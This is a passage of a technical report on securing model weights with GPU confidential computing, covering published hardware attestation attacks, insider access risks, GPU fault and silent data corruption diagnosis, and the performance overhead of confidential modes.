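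Firmware versions matter because a flaw can let an attacker change the debug setting after the check. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such an attack on SEV-SNP, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attacker needs control of the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's design already treats as untrusted, but does not need physical access. The researchers turned on debugging in a production CVM after attestation, and the CVM could not detect it. They also forged attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors, and AMD has listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

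In February, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw, in a debug interface on the chip. A privileged attacker could enable the interface and might then read or alter protected data. AMD rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and has provided firmware fixes. An operator who rents servers has to rely on the provider to install them, but the key server can refuse any host that reports older firmware.

### What root can do inside the CVM

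Attestation identifies the software that started in the CVM, but it doesn't restrict what that software or its users do next. Root can still use inter-process memory handles, which the operations guide lists as supported in single-GPU mode, or add code to the serving program that copies the weights out of the GPU with ordinary CUDA calls.

Root may also be able to read the weights in the CVM's memory while they load, or take the decryption key. Disabling CUDA-GDB, core dumps and performance counters doesn't prevent these attacks, and the attacks don't change the GPU's attestation report.

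Confidential computing therefore protects the weights from the host's staff. It protects them from the model owner's staff only if they can't log in to the CVM or run their own code there. If an owner turns on CC-On but leaves every on-call engineer with root in the CVM, the provider is excluded, but the risk from the owner's insiders hardly changes.

NVIDIA's template closes the CVM by disabling SSH, the usual remote login service, and providing no root shell. The key server can enforce this because an image with a login service has a different hash. But the measurements have to cover the whole system disk. If they cover only the firmware and kernel, someone could change a program on the disk without changing any value that the key server checks. A read-only disk that the kernel verifies against a measured hash prevents this.

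The right to approve images then becomes as sensitive as root access was before. Anyone who can register a new hash can register an image that copies the weights to another machine, and the key server will give that image the key. Two people should approve each hash, and one of them should be able to trace the image to reviewed source code. The same applies to configuration that the CVM reads after it starts, such as a list of plugins, because the measurements may not include it.

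A closed CVM also has to send out some information so that people can operate it. The template lets it contact the key server, the store of container images, and either an NVIDIA service or a local cache that supplies reference data. The key server sends its attestation logs, without user data, to the security monitoring system. An operator should review any additional log or metric that leaves the CVM, since a serving program could put prompts in it.

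### Leaks between the CVM and the GPU

Even with a correct report and a closed CVM, the host can observe some of the traffic between the CVM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues looked for leaks on six data paths and found that several carry unencrypted information that an intruder on the host could read or alter.

| Data path | What the host can learn or change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Headers and queue positions; may reorder, repeat or drop commands | Commands and their results are encrypted |
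| Small memory transfers by that processor | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing | The contents are encrypted |
| Memory fault reports | When a fault occurs | The contents are encrypted, and faults are rare |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others | The GPU checks signatures on the commands |
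| Erasing freed memory | The erase commands; may falsify the signal that erasing has finished | The GPU checks signatures on the commands |
| CUDA programs, including the transfer of weights | Unknown | NVIDIA's software on this path is closed-source |

Changing the order of commands could disrupt the model's work, but the researchers didn't use it to read any data. The false completion signal is more worrying in principle, because the driver might reuse memory before the GPU has erased it. But that memory should still be inside the Compute Protected Region, which the host can't read.

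The last row has the biggest gap in the evidence. Weights travel through CUDA, and Gu and colleagues couldn't observe how CUDA protects them. They saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' encryption keys, so they inferred that it encrypts large transfers. The inference is reasonable and matches NVIDIA's description, but it isn't independent confirmation.

The experiments also covered only one H100 at a time, with 550- and 570-series drivers. Later drivers may have fixed some of the leaks, and Blackwell may behave differently. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining command information and making transfer times less revealing. None of the leaks yielded weights, so they are a weak reason to avoid confidential computing. They matter more to an operator who wants to hide when the model is busy or what kind of work it is doing.

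PPCIe's inability to replace its encryption keys is also a security weakness. The R580 notes warn that a sophisticated attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key. PPCIe operators should therefore schedule CVM restarts, which create new keys, even when nothing is wrong.

### Physical attacks on processor attestation

Researchers have also attacked the processor's part of the evidence through the server's memory modules. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail. They built an interposer, a circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them.

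Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because the processor's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. By comparing these values on a fully updated machine, the researchers recovered a key that Intel processors use to authenticate TDX reports. They could then sign false reports that looked genuine, even for software running without any protection.

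This also defeated GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A key server deceived this way would send the weight key to a machine the attacker can read. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weight files, so access controls on stored weights remain useful.

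The weakness is partly in how verifiers combine the evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a check that uses a TDX report and a GPU report, but two valid reports may come from different machines.

 

Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service, collects evidence from the processor and the GPU separately, then forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. An IETF draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud covers cases where a verifier needs proof that the processor, the CVM and the GPUs are cryptographically bound together. This binding would make it harder for an attacker to use another computer's GPU report. It may not help if the attacker can forge the processor's report, because the CVM's software takes part in the binding.

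*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer made from about $159 of parts. It makes the memory module discard selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data without detecting the dropped writes. An attacker needs brief physical access to install it, and can then carry out the attack entirely in software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers turned on the debug flag of a running CVM and read its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They then restored the original data. The CVM kept running and its attestation status did not change, so repeated attestation would not have revealed the attack. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. TDX's stronger memory integrity mode prevents the first attack but not the second. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*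 notes that the effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited.

The processor makers don't plan to defend current products against these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) also maintained that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption of existing processors. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA learned of TEE.fail in June 2025, acknowledged it and was preparing a public statement.

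Until new hardware fixes the problem, an operator has to control where the servers are and who can touch them. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying a server's location or accepting only processors from an approved list. A company that serves its own models can do this more easily than a network that anyone may join, because it knows which servers it has bought or rented. With an approved list, a key stolen from a processor that isn't on the list should not be enough to obtain the weights.

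The list doesn't help if someone tampers with an approved server. De Meulemeester and colleagues include rogue technicians and tampering during delivery among the possible routes for an attack, and their interposer takes minutes to install. Repairs therefore need supervision even when the weights are no longer in memory, because a device fitted during the repair could read them after the host returns to service. Before putting the host back on the approved list, the operator should have a second person inspect the memory slots.

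## Diagnosing hardware faults and silent data corruption

GPU memory can develop errors, GPUs can overheat or disappear from the PCIe bus, and the links between them can corrupt data. Engineers can identify these faults from error codes and sensor readings, which contain no weights. A GPU can also produce wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). SDC is much harder to diagnose because the fault may appear only when the GPU runs the real model.

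### How often GPUs fail

The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on roughly 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a serving host with eight GPUs would fail about once every eight months, and a fleet of 1,000 such hosts would have about four failures a day. These estimates are rough because serving puts a different load on GPUs than training does.

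*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gives separate rates for each kind of fault. It covers 895 days of data from A100s and 146 days from H100s on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The table shows the average time between errors on one server, which usually has four GPUs.

| Error | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
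| GPU System Processor (GSP) stops responding | 25 days | 20 years |
| NVLink error | 49 days | None seen |
| Lost communication with the power controller | 3.4 years | None seen |
| Memory error that the GPU contained | 20 years | 4.3 years |
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 24 years | 3.2 years |

The GSP is a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work. It was the A100's least reliable component, and nearly all of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or restarted the server.

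The H100 was more reliable in these respects, but its memory was less reliable. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 10 years, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 GB instead of 40 GB. In a fleet of 1,000 hosts with eight GPUs each, the H100 rate would mean one such error every 11 hours.

The H100 figures are based on few errors, including only three from the GSP. These H100s were also part of GH200 modules, which combine a CPU and a GPU. Cui and colleagues think this tight integration prevented some faults, so servers with eight separate H100s may have more bus and link errors.

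Wan and colleagues counted failures in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. They recorded 19,968 CUDA errors, 5,506 jobs that stopped making progress, 188 GPU memory errors and 76 unavailable GPUs. The same symptom can have different causes. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 illegal memory accesses. Hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of them, and mistakes in the code caused the other 41.

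### What evidence identifies each fault

The driver's XID codes identify most faults, and engineers use counters and simple tests to confirm them.

| Fault | Main evidence | Use of memory contents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Error counts, XID 94 or 95, number of spare rows used | None for locating the faulty row |
| GPU off the bus | XID 79, GPU missing from the list of PCIe devices | None, and software can't reach them |
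| NVLink error | XID 74, counts of damaged and repeated messages, bandwidth tests | None |
| Overheating | Temperature, clock speed, reason for any slowdown | None |
| GSP failure | XID 119 or 120 | None for the operator |
| SDC | Tests with known answers, comparison with another GPU | The test may need real weights and inputs |

Data-centre GPUs store extra bits alongside the data in memory, so they can correct one wrong bit and detect two. When a GPU finds an error that it can't correct, it tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. If it can't, it tries to contain the error by ending the program that used the faulty memory. On the Delta supercomputer's H100s, replacement worked for 59% of these errors and containment for another 33%. The remaining 8% spread beyond the faulty program or left the GPU needing a reset. An engineer can use these events and the number of spare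 rows left to decide whether to replace the GPU.

When a GPU falls off the bus, the cause is often a loose connection or a contact damaged by repeated heating and cooling. NVLink checks each message for damage and resends any that are damaged. Many link errors are therefore harmless, but on Delta's A100s, 54% of the jobs that encountered a link error failed. Because 42% of the link errors affected at least two GPUs, an engineer should check both ends of a link before replacing either GPU. Made-up data is enough to test the link.

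For all these faults, frequent monitoring is more useful than detailed monitoring. ByteDance's system checks for overheated or missing GPUs every 10 seconds. Without that check, a job that had lost a GPU would wait about 10 minutes for a timeout. While Delta was still being tested, one uncontained memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone that the GPU needed a reset.

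### Whether engineers need the memory contents

ByteDance's records suggest that engineers rarely need to read memory to deal with a hardware fault. Silent data corruption (SDC) can produce NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. NaN values accounted for 148 of about 45,800 failures, or 0.3%. In 19 of the company's largest jobs, automatic checks identified the machine to remove in 33% of failures, and retrying solved another 23%. Only 1.23% required engineers to replay the job on smaller groups of machines, which they could do without reading the memory.

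The claim is weaker for software faults. An engineer who suspects a bug in a GPU function may want to see the values that triggered it, which a reduced core dump leaves out. The engineer may not know at first whether the cause is software or hardware, as ByteDance's illegal memory accesses show. The records also can't include SDC that nobody noticed.

### How a circuit can fail only for some data

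Each circuit in a GPU has to finish its calculation before the clock cycle ends. A manufacturing defect or ageing can make a circuit slightly too slow. If its result arrives late, the GPU stores a wrong value and continues.

The time a circuit needs depends on the numbers it receives. When a simple adder adds 1 to the binary number 01111111, a carry has to pass from each bit to the next, and all eight bits change. Adding 1 to 01000000 changes only one bit. A weak circuit may finish the second sum in time but not the first. GPUs use faster designs, but some inputs still take longer than others. Heat, voltage and the load on neighbouring circuits also affect the timing.

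Error correction in memory doesn't detect calculation faults, because it protects data only after the GPU has stored it. If a circuit calculates the wrong sum, the memory stores that sum without detecting an error.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption (2026)* used three million hours of simulator time to simulate defects in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Many earlier studies had altered values in software according to assumed patterns. The study describes errors that change several bits at once and errors that follow the boundaries of a warp, a group of threads that execute together. A detection method tested only on single changed bits may therefore perform worse on real faults.

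### What studies of training found

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) examined 15 servers that a cloud provider had removed from production because of silent data corruption. Their accelerators may not have been NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers compared the results of running the same training on a faulty server and a healthy one. All the healthy servers produced exactly the same numbers, so any difference had to come from the faulty one.

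Error rates varied widely between servers. One server got about 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. On another, the only errors affected about one value in 135 trillion. Three servers made no errors in this test, although they had failed the provider's own checks. The errors were also intermittent. In a separate test, one server worked correctly for 450 training steps before its results began to differ.

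The effect on the model was usually small but unpredictable. During training from scratch, the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, was almost identical on faulty and healthy servers, even though the weights gradually diverged. When the researchers adapted an existing model to answer questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%.

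Other studies have simulated faults to see which ones cause lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports NaN values, brief jumps in the loss and permanent changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious result limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate error isn't always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others affect every later step.

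Real cases appear to be uncommon. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to SDC during 54 days of Llama 3 training. Training failed about once every 2.78 hours, so these six were about 1% of all failures. They also cite Google's estimate of one SDC event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures depend on someone noticing the corruption.

### How operators detect it

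One way to check a GPU for faults is to run a calculation whose correct answer is known. NVIDIA's test program for this, Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), found only 70% of silent data corruption cases at ByteDance, so a GPU that passes may still be faulty. ByteDance added its own test, in which each machine loads a small reference model with predefined weights and runs one training step on a fixed input. The result must match the expected one bit for bit.

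If that test finds nothing and the job still fails after retries and a return to older code, ByteDance's system replays the job on groups of machines. Each replay uses fewer layers but keeps the original way of splitting the model within a group. Suppose that machine 13 in a set of 24 is faulty. The system divides the machines into six groups of four and runs a replay on each group, then does the same with six different groups. One group fails each time, and machine 13 is the only machine in both failing groups.

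These methods take time. In two production jobs, ByteDance needed an average of 71 minutes to resolve a failure involving NaN values, compared with 10 seconds for a GPU memory error.

Another approach is to add checksums to each matrix multiplication, so the program can verify the result without repeating the whole calculation. Ma and colleagues found that this didn't detect silent data corruption reliably. They concluded that repeating the calculation on other hardware may be the best method in practice.

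### What is known about serving

Much less evidence exists about SDC on serving hosts. According to Ma and colleagues, most earlier research on SDC in deep learning concerned inference but commonly used simulated faults, which may differ from real ones. Recent work on large language models, such as *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, has focused on training. None of these studies measures how often production hosts return corrupted replies.

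An error can spread further in training than in serving because all the training machines combine their results at every step. A serving host's errors affect only its own users, unless it passes attention caches or weights to other hosts. However, a training team can watch the loss for sudden jumps, and a serving host has no equivalent signal. In serving, a single wrong value may change one word of a reply or nothing at all. If the wrong value enters the attention cache, it can affect the rest of that conversation. A corrupted weight can affect every reply until the program reloads the model.

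An operator can look for silent data corruption by also sending some requests to a second host and comparing the replies. Replies from two healthy hosts may differ slightly, because batching changes the order in which a GPU adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the results. The operator has to either keep the batches identical or tolerate small differences, and tolerating them would hide small errors. The second host also receives users' prompts, so it needs the same protection as the first.

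This method is slow to find rare faults. Suppose a faulty host corrupts one reply in 10,000 and the operator compares one in 1,000. On average, the operator would find one corrupted reply for every 10 million that the host sends. At 20 replies per second, the host would take about six days to send that many.

### Why a test may need the real model

A data-dependent fault may never appear in a standard test. ByteDance had a silent data corruption fault that occurred irregularly and affected only certain data types, and its engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Wan and colleagues explain that such tests change the job's pattern of calculation and communication, which makes a fault harder to reproduce.

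On a serving host, the weights supply one of the two numbers in many multiplications. The weights don't change, so a weak circuit may repeatedly receive the same values that cause it to fail. Made-up weights might never contain those values. The prompts determine the other number, so reproducing a fault may also require the conversation that first triggered it.

The test also has to load the GPU the same way normal service does. Ma and colleagues found that when they compared results more often, the accelerators did less work and made fewer errors. One server showed differences at every training step under light monitoring but very few under close monitoring. A debugger that repeatedly pauses the GPU could therefore hide the fault an engineer is looking for.

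An engineer can test a suspect GPU with the real model without seeing the weights. A program can run the model on that GPU, compare the result with a healthy GPU's and report whether they match. But if the GPU goes back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can't repeat a test that depends on secret weights. The operator can first try to reproduce the fault with a public model of similar design. If that fails, the operator may have to retire the GPU without learning the cause. ByteDance prioritizes quick removal over exact diagnosis, and sometimes removes several healthy machines along with a faulty one.

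### What the host can no longer see in CC-On

In CC-On mode, the host has no GPU driver, so the provider's staff, who replace faulty hardware, lose most of their GPU monitoring. The customer can see the error codes inside the CVM but can't repair the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), a practical reason to leave the driver out is that with it installed, the host would take control of the GPU and couldn't assign it to the CVM.

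The provider still has some evidence besides the BMC's health data. The host's operating system should detect when a GPU disappears from the PCIe bus. When one CVM has several Blackwell GPUs, the provider runs Fabric Manager and can probably see NVSwitch faults too. In PPCIe, those fault reports stay inside the CVM.

The customer can restore much of the lost monitoring by sending the provider a few readings:

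- the time and the GPU's serial number
- the XID code, without program names or memory addresses
- memory error counts and the number of replaced rows
- temperature and any slowdown

The CVM should send these logs immediately, because a crash could destroy any that exist only in its memory. The provider and customer also have to agree on who acts on them. Otherwise a fault could continue unnoticed, like the 17-day memory error on Delta.

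The provider can test a GPU after the customer has finished with it, as the cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues did. Some of the faulty servers in that study had passed their tests before training and failed them later, so testing only at installation isn't enough. These tests may still miss a fault that depends on the customer's model.

### What a reset erases

On an ordinary host, an engineer can leave a crashed program in place and examine its memory. In CC-On mode, restarting the driver or the CVM requires a reset that wipes device memory. Error counts since the last restart can also disappear, though the GPU's permanent store keeps lifetime counts.

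This matters little for most faults, provided the CVM has already sent out the error codes. A GSP failure requires a reset or restart on an ordinary host too. CC-On doesn't support GPU core dumps, so an engineer would have few ways to use the memory contents even before the reset.

Losing the contents of GPU memory in a reset is more serious for silent data corruption. The serving program can reload the weights, but the prompt, attention cache and intermediate results are gone unless the program kept a copy outside the GPU. A reset may also stop an intermittent fault for a while, leaving it unexplained.

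A serving program could collect better evidence if, before the reset, it repeated any calculation that gave an invalid result, first on the same GPU and then on another GPU in the CVM. A different answer from the same GPU would suggest an intermittent hardware fault. If both GPUs produce the same invalid result, the cause is more likely the software or the weights. The program would need to report only which of these happened. This adapts a method that Altenbernd and colleagues tested in training, and it needs no access to memory from outside the program.

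### Failures that look like broken hardware

Confidential computing mode can cause failures that resemble hardware faults. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025), the R580 notes discussed earlier, describe several. Later releases may have fixed some of them.

The PPCIe crash that occurs when an encryption key runs out of starting values can look like a hardware fault. An engineer can tell them apart because the crash should affect any host that has moved enough data since its CVM started, whereas a hardware fault usually stays with one GPU. Restarting the CVM clears the crash but may also hide a real hardware fault for a while, so the engineer should record how much data the host had transferred.

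Some test programs fail on healthy hardware. NVIDIA expects its sample program for measuring bandwidth between GPUs to fail in PPCIe, so an engineer who used it to check NVLink could wrongly conclude that a link was broken. One function for synchronizing several GPUs also returns an illegal memory access error in PPCIe, which faulty memory can cause too. With a single GPU in CC-On, the CVM can't run tests between GPUs.

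Firmware can cause similar confusion. Version 1.6.0 for Hopper servers increased the risk of a GPU or NVSwitch falling off the PCIe bus when the power was switched off and on. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.7.0 and recommends 1.8.0 or later. Checking the firmware version first could save a technician from opening the server to look for a loose connection.

CC-On may also make accidental data corruption between the CVM and the GPU easier to detect, because the tag that reveals tampering with an encrypted transfer should reveal this corruption too.

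### Checks that run inside the CVM

An operator can put a hardware test in the approved CVM image and let it send out only "pass" or "fail". ByteDance's reference model is a good basis for this test because it uses predefined weights and a fixed input. For faults that depend on the real weights, the test can run the production model on a fixed prompt and compare the numerical output with a value recorded on a healthy host. Both hosts must use the same GPU type, software version and batch size, and split the model the same way, or rounding differences could make a healthy GPU fail.

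A separate check can confirm that the weights in device memory are correct:

1. On a host that has passed its other tests, a program loads the model in the production configuration and calculates a hash of each block of weights.
2. The operator stores these hashes in the approved image or in a signed file.
3. On each production host, the same program calculates the hashes again after loading the model and at regular intervals.
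4. The program compares them inside the CVM and reports whether they all match.

The operator can't rely on the hashes of the stored weight files, because the serving program may rearrange the weights or change their numerical format while loading them. The check should cause little delay. A GPU that reads memory at 8 TB per second could read its 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model in about 16 milliseconds, although calculating the hashes would take longer.

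The hashes can reveal damage during loading, or weights that a software bug has overwritten. They can't show that the GPU multiplies correctly, so the operator also needs the test with a known answer. Neither test proves that a GPU is healthy. Running them on a hot, busy GPU or at start-up should find more faults. Two of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied made the most errors in the first few training steps, probably because the load was higher then.

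A pass-or-fail result reveals almost nothing about the weights. Even if an attacker controlled the test and used each result to leak one bit, they would need about 15 million years to leak a terabyte at one test per minute. The hashes should stay inside the CVM, because an outsider could use them to check whether a block of weights matches a public model. The test program can read all the weights, so the operator should review it as strictly as the serving program.

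When a test fails, the repair team needs slightly more information. The report can include the GPU's serial number, the name of the test and which bits differed, without giving the values. The pattern of wrong bits may help an engineer identify the faulty circuit.

Newer GPUs may do part of this work themselves. NVIDIA advertises a dedicated engine for reliability and diagnostics in Blackwell, and health checks during normal operation in Vera Rubin. A self-test built into the chip could report a fault without giving any program access to the weights. Before relying on one, an operator should ask NVIDIA which circuits it tests, whether it works in CC-On, and whether the host can read the result.

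## Diagnosing performance problems without counters

A slow GPU may not report an error code the way a faulty one often does. To find out why a host is slow, engineers normally use traces and performance counters. In CC-On mode they lose the counters and most of the trace. They also need to know how much the mode slows a healthy host, so they don't mistake that slowdown for a fault.

### Which problems need production traffic

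The table lists four common reasons for profiling a serving host.

| Problem | What engineers normally examine | Does it need production traffic to appear? |
|---|---|---|
| A slow kernel | A trace to find the kernel, counters to find the cause | Usually not, if a test uses the same batch size and conversation lengths |
| One slow GPU in a group | A trace of every GPU in the group | No, but it needs that particular GPU under a realistic load |
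| Uneven expert load | Tokens sent to each expert, and how long GPUs wait | Yes, or a close imitation |
| A regression after a driver change | Traces from before and after the change | Usually not, though some regressions affect only certain batch sizes |

GPUs that share a model usually exchange results at every layer, so one slow GPU can delay seven healthy ones. A profiler trace can be misleading here, because the healthy GPUs spend longer in their communication kernels while they wait, and the slow GPU spends the least time there.

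Uneven expert load has a similar effect in a mixture-of-experts model. If different experts are on different GPUs and one GPU receives twice the average number of tokens, the others wait for it. The imbalance depends on what users write, so it can occur on working hardware and may disappear when users ask about something else.

### What CC-On removes or distorts

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200s and found that Nsight Systems still runs in CC-On mode but disables GPU tracing. Engineers can still trace calls from the CPU to the driver, so they get about half the usual timeline.

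CUDA's event timers are inaccurate in this mode and can report negative durations. These errors can also slow the model, because serving software often includes an autotuner that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. With unreliable timings, it may keep a slow one. Asad and Grunseid avoided this by using a clock register on the GPU instead. They describe the restriction on event timing as a deliberate defence against side channels, but NVIDIA wrote in August 2025 that a later release might support the function.

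A CUDA feature called Programmatic Dependent Launch lets one kernel start before the previous one has finished. In confidential computing mode, a program that uses this feature still gives correct results, but the kernels don't overlap. According to NVIDIA, the feature works normally if the program launches the kernels through a CUDA graph. A new gap between two kernels may therefore come from the mode rather than a fault.

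### The normal slowdown on Hopper

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) used vLLM to run three models on an H100 and an H200, with confidential computing mode on and off. The prompts came from a public collection of conversations. With one request at a time, the mode slowed the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 6.9% on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200, and a 14-billion-parameter model by 4.6% and 6.2%. The delay before the first token grew more, by 18% to 26% for these two models.

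The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost almost nothing on the H100, which the study attributes to the model's size. But it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, while the H100 could read the model's 35 GB or so of 4-bit weights from memory more than 100 times a second. Most fixed delays would be hard to notice in a program this slow, so the result is weak evidence of how much a well-tuned large model would lose.

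In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found a similar performance loss for a small model, measuring 4.4% to 7.5% for Llama 2 7B run with vLLM on H100s rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The loss shrank as batches and prompts grew, because the GPU did more calculation for each fixed delay. They had to compare two types of rented machine, so some of the loss may come from differences between the machines. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on an H200.

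Confidential computing mode slows down loading a model far more than running it. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used one H100 to serve three models of seven or eight billion parameters in turn. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with requests that arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts, or at a rate that rose to a peak and then fell. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with the mode off. Once a model was in memory, it processed requests at the same rate with the mode on or off. The extra time went into moving encrypted weights to the GPU.

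The effect on users depended on the deadline. The server met a 40-second deadline for 50% of requests with the mode on and 70% with it off. It met an 80-second deadline for more than 90% of requests in both cases. If an operator keeps one model loaded, this loading delay occurs only at start-up.

A more recent test found larger losses even with a single model loaded. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent requests at a fixed rate to Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on Google Cloud. The delay before the first token rose by 22% and 28%. Total throughput fell by 15% and 17.5%. (The study gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure.)

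Confidential mode also made the larger model, Qwen3, reach its maximum throughput with fewer requests in progress. At 32 requests, it had reached that limit with the mode on but not with it off, and the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds instead of 2.9. An engineer could easily take this delay as a sign of a broken host, but the gap fell to 9.7% at 40 and 50 requests, when both configurations were close to their limits. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They didn't profile the system, so they can't say what caused the losses.

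Not every performance loss of this size comes from encryption. In PPCIe mode, version 2.26.2 of the NCCL library slowed applications by up to 10%, a problem NVIDIA fixed in 2.26.3. An operator who had accepted a 10% loss as normal for the mode would have had no reason to upgrade.

### Where the time goes on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid's B200 study explains much of this variation. They ran each comparison on the same host and disks, changing only the GPU's mode and the virtual machine's protection. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, but standard serving software often lost 30% to 40%.

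Part of the loss comes from starting kernels. Each time the CPU submitted work to the GPU, it took about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 outside it. This gives a rough minimum for the slowdown:

extra time per decoding step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

A small test program submitted 181 kernels in each step. With the mode on, a step took 2.4 times as long. The extra time was about 20 microseconds per kernel, so the formula gives only a lower bound. When the program recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph and submitted it once, the step took only 4% longer. With eight GPUs in one CVM, a single launch took about 31 microseconds.

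Another part of the slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on the standard version of SGLang, a serving engine. With a patch that moved the copy to a separate thread, another model lost less than 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst one.

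Larger models also lose performance to encrypted NVLink traffic. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Reply length mattered more. The loss was 14.4% for 256-token replies and about 1% for 2,048-token replies, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the GPUs process the prompt. If users start asking for shorter replies, a healthy service can therefore seem to have a new fault.

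| Setup | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One H100 or H200, 8B and 14B models, one request at a time (Zhu, Yin and colleagues) | 4.6% to 8.8% |
| One H100, Llama 2 7B (Chrapek and colleagues) | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| One H100, fixed request rate (Wang and colleagues) | 15% to 17.5% |
| One H100, switching between models (Martínez Ibarra and colleagues) | 31% to 41% |
| One B200, standard SGLang (Asad and Grunseid) | 34% to 39% |
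| One B200, patched SGLang (Asad and Grunseid) | Usually under 1% |
| Eight B200s, long replies (Asad and Grunseid) | About 3% |

The B200 figures come from one company, Confidential.ai, and a single host. Most are from single runs, which could vary by about two percentage points. Results across all the studies vary too widely for an operator to rely on any one figure, so each operator should measure its own model with the mode on and off before deploying it.

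### The cost of losing GPUDirect RDMA

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data for another host must pass through both CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Encrypting the network connection can add up to 90% overhead, depending on the method.

This matters most to fleets that process prompts on one group of hosts and generate replies on another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the attention cache of an 8,000-token conversation is about 2.6 GB, which would take 0.07 seconds to move at 40 GB per second and 0.9 seconds at 3 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid expected this arrangement to be harder to build in confidential mode but didn't measure it.

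An operator can avoid the transfer by processing the prompt and writing the reply on the same host, unless the model is too large for one host. In either case, a transfer rate of 3 GB per second isn't evidence of a faulty network card.

### Profiling a copy in CC-DevTools

An engineer can load made-up weights onto a test host in CC-DevTools mode and use the normal profilers there. The test host has most of the same delays as production. This method works well for slow kernels and for regressions that a fixed test can trigger.

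The profiler adds delays of its own. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a GPU debug mode, probably CC-DevTools, to time individual submissions. They used the traced runs only to find where the time went, and measured throughput in separate runs without tracing.

A copy is less useful when one particular GPU is slow. The operator can drain the affected host and switch it to CC-DevTools, but the reset this requires may clear the problem. Eight-GPU services on Hopper run in PPCIe, which NVIDIA's profilers don't support. Engineers would probably have to profile the copy in CC-Off, so they would miss any delays caused by encryption.

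### What random weights hide

The speed of most kernels depends on the size and format of the matrices, not on the numbers in them, so random weights of the same size and format are enough to find a badly chosen kernel or a slow driver. Using random weights also makes the test host much less attractive to a thief, although profiling it still reveals the model's architecture.

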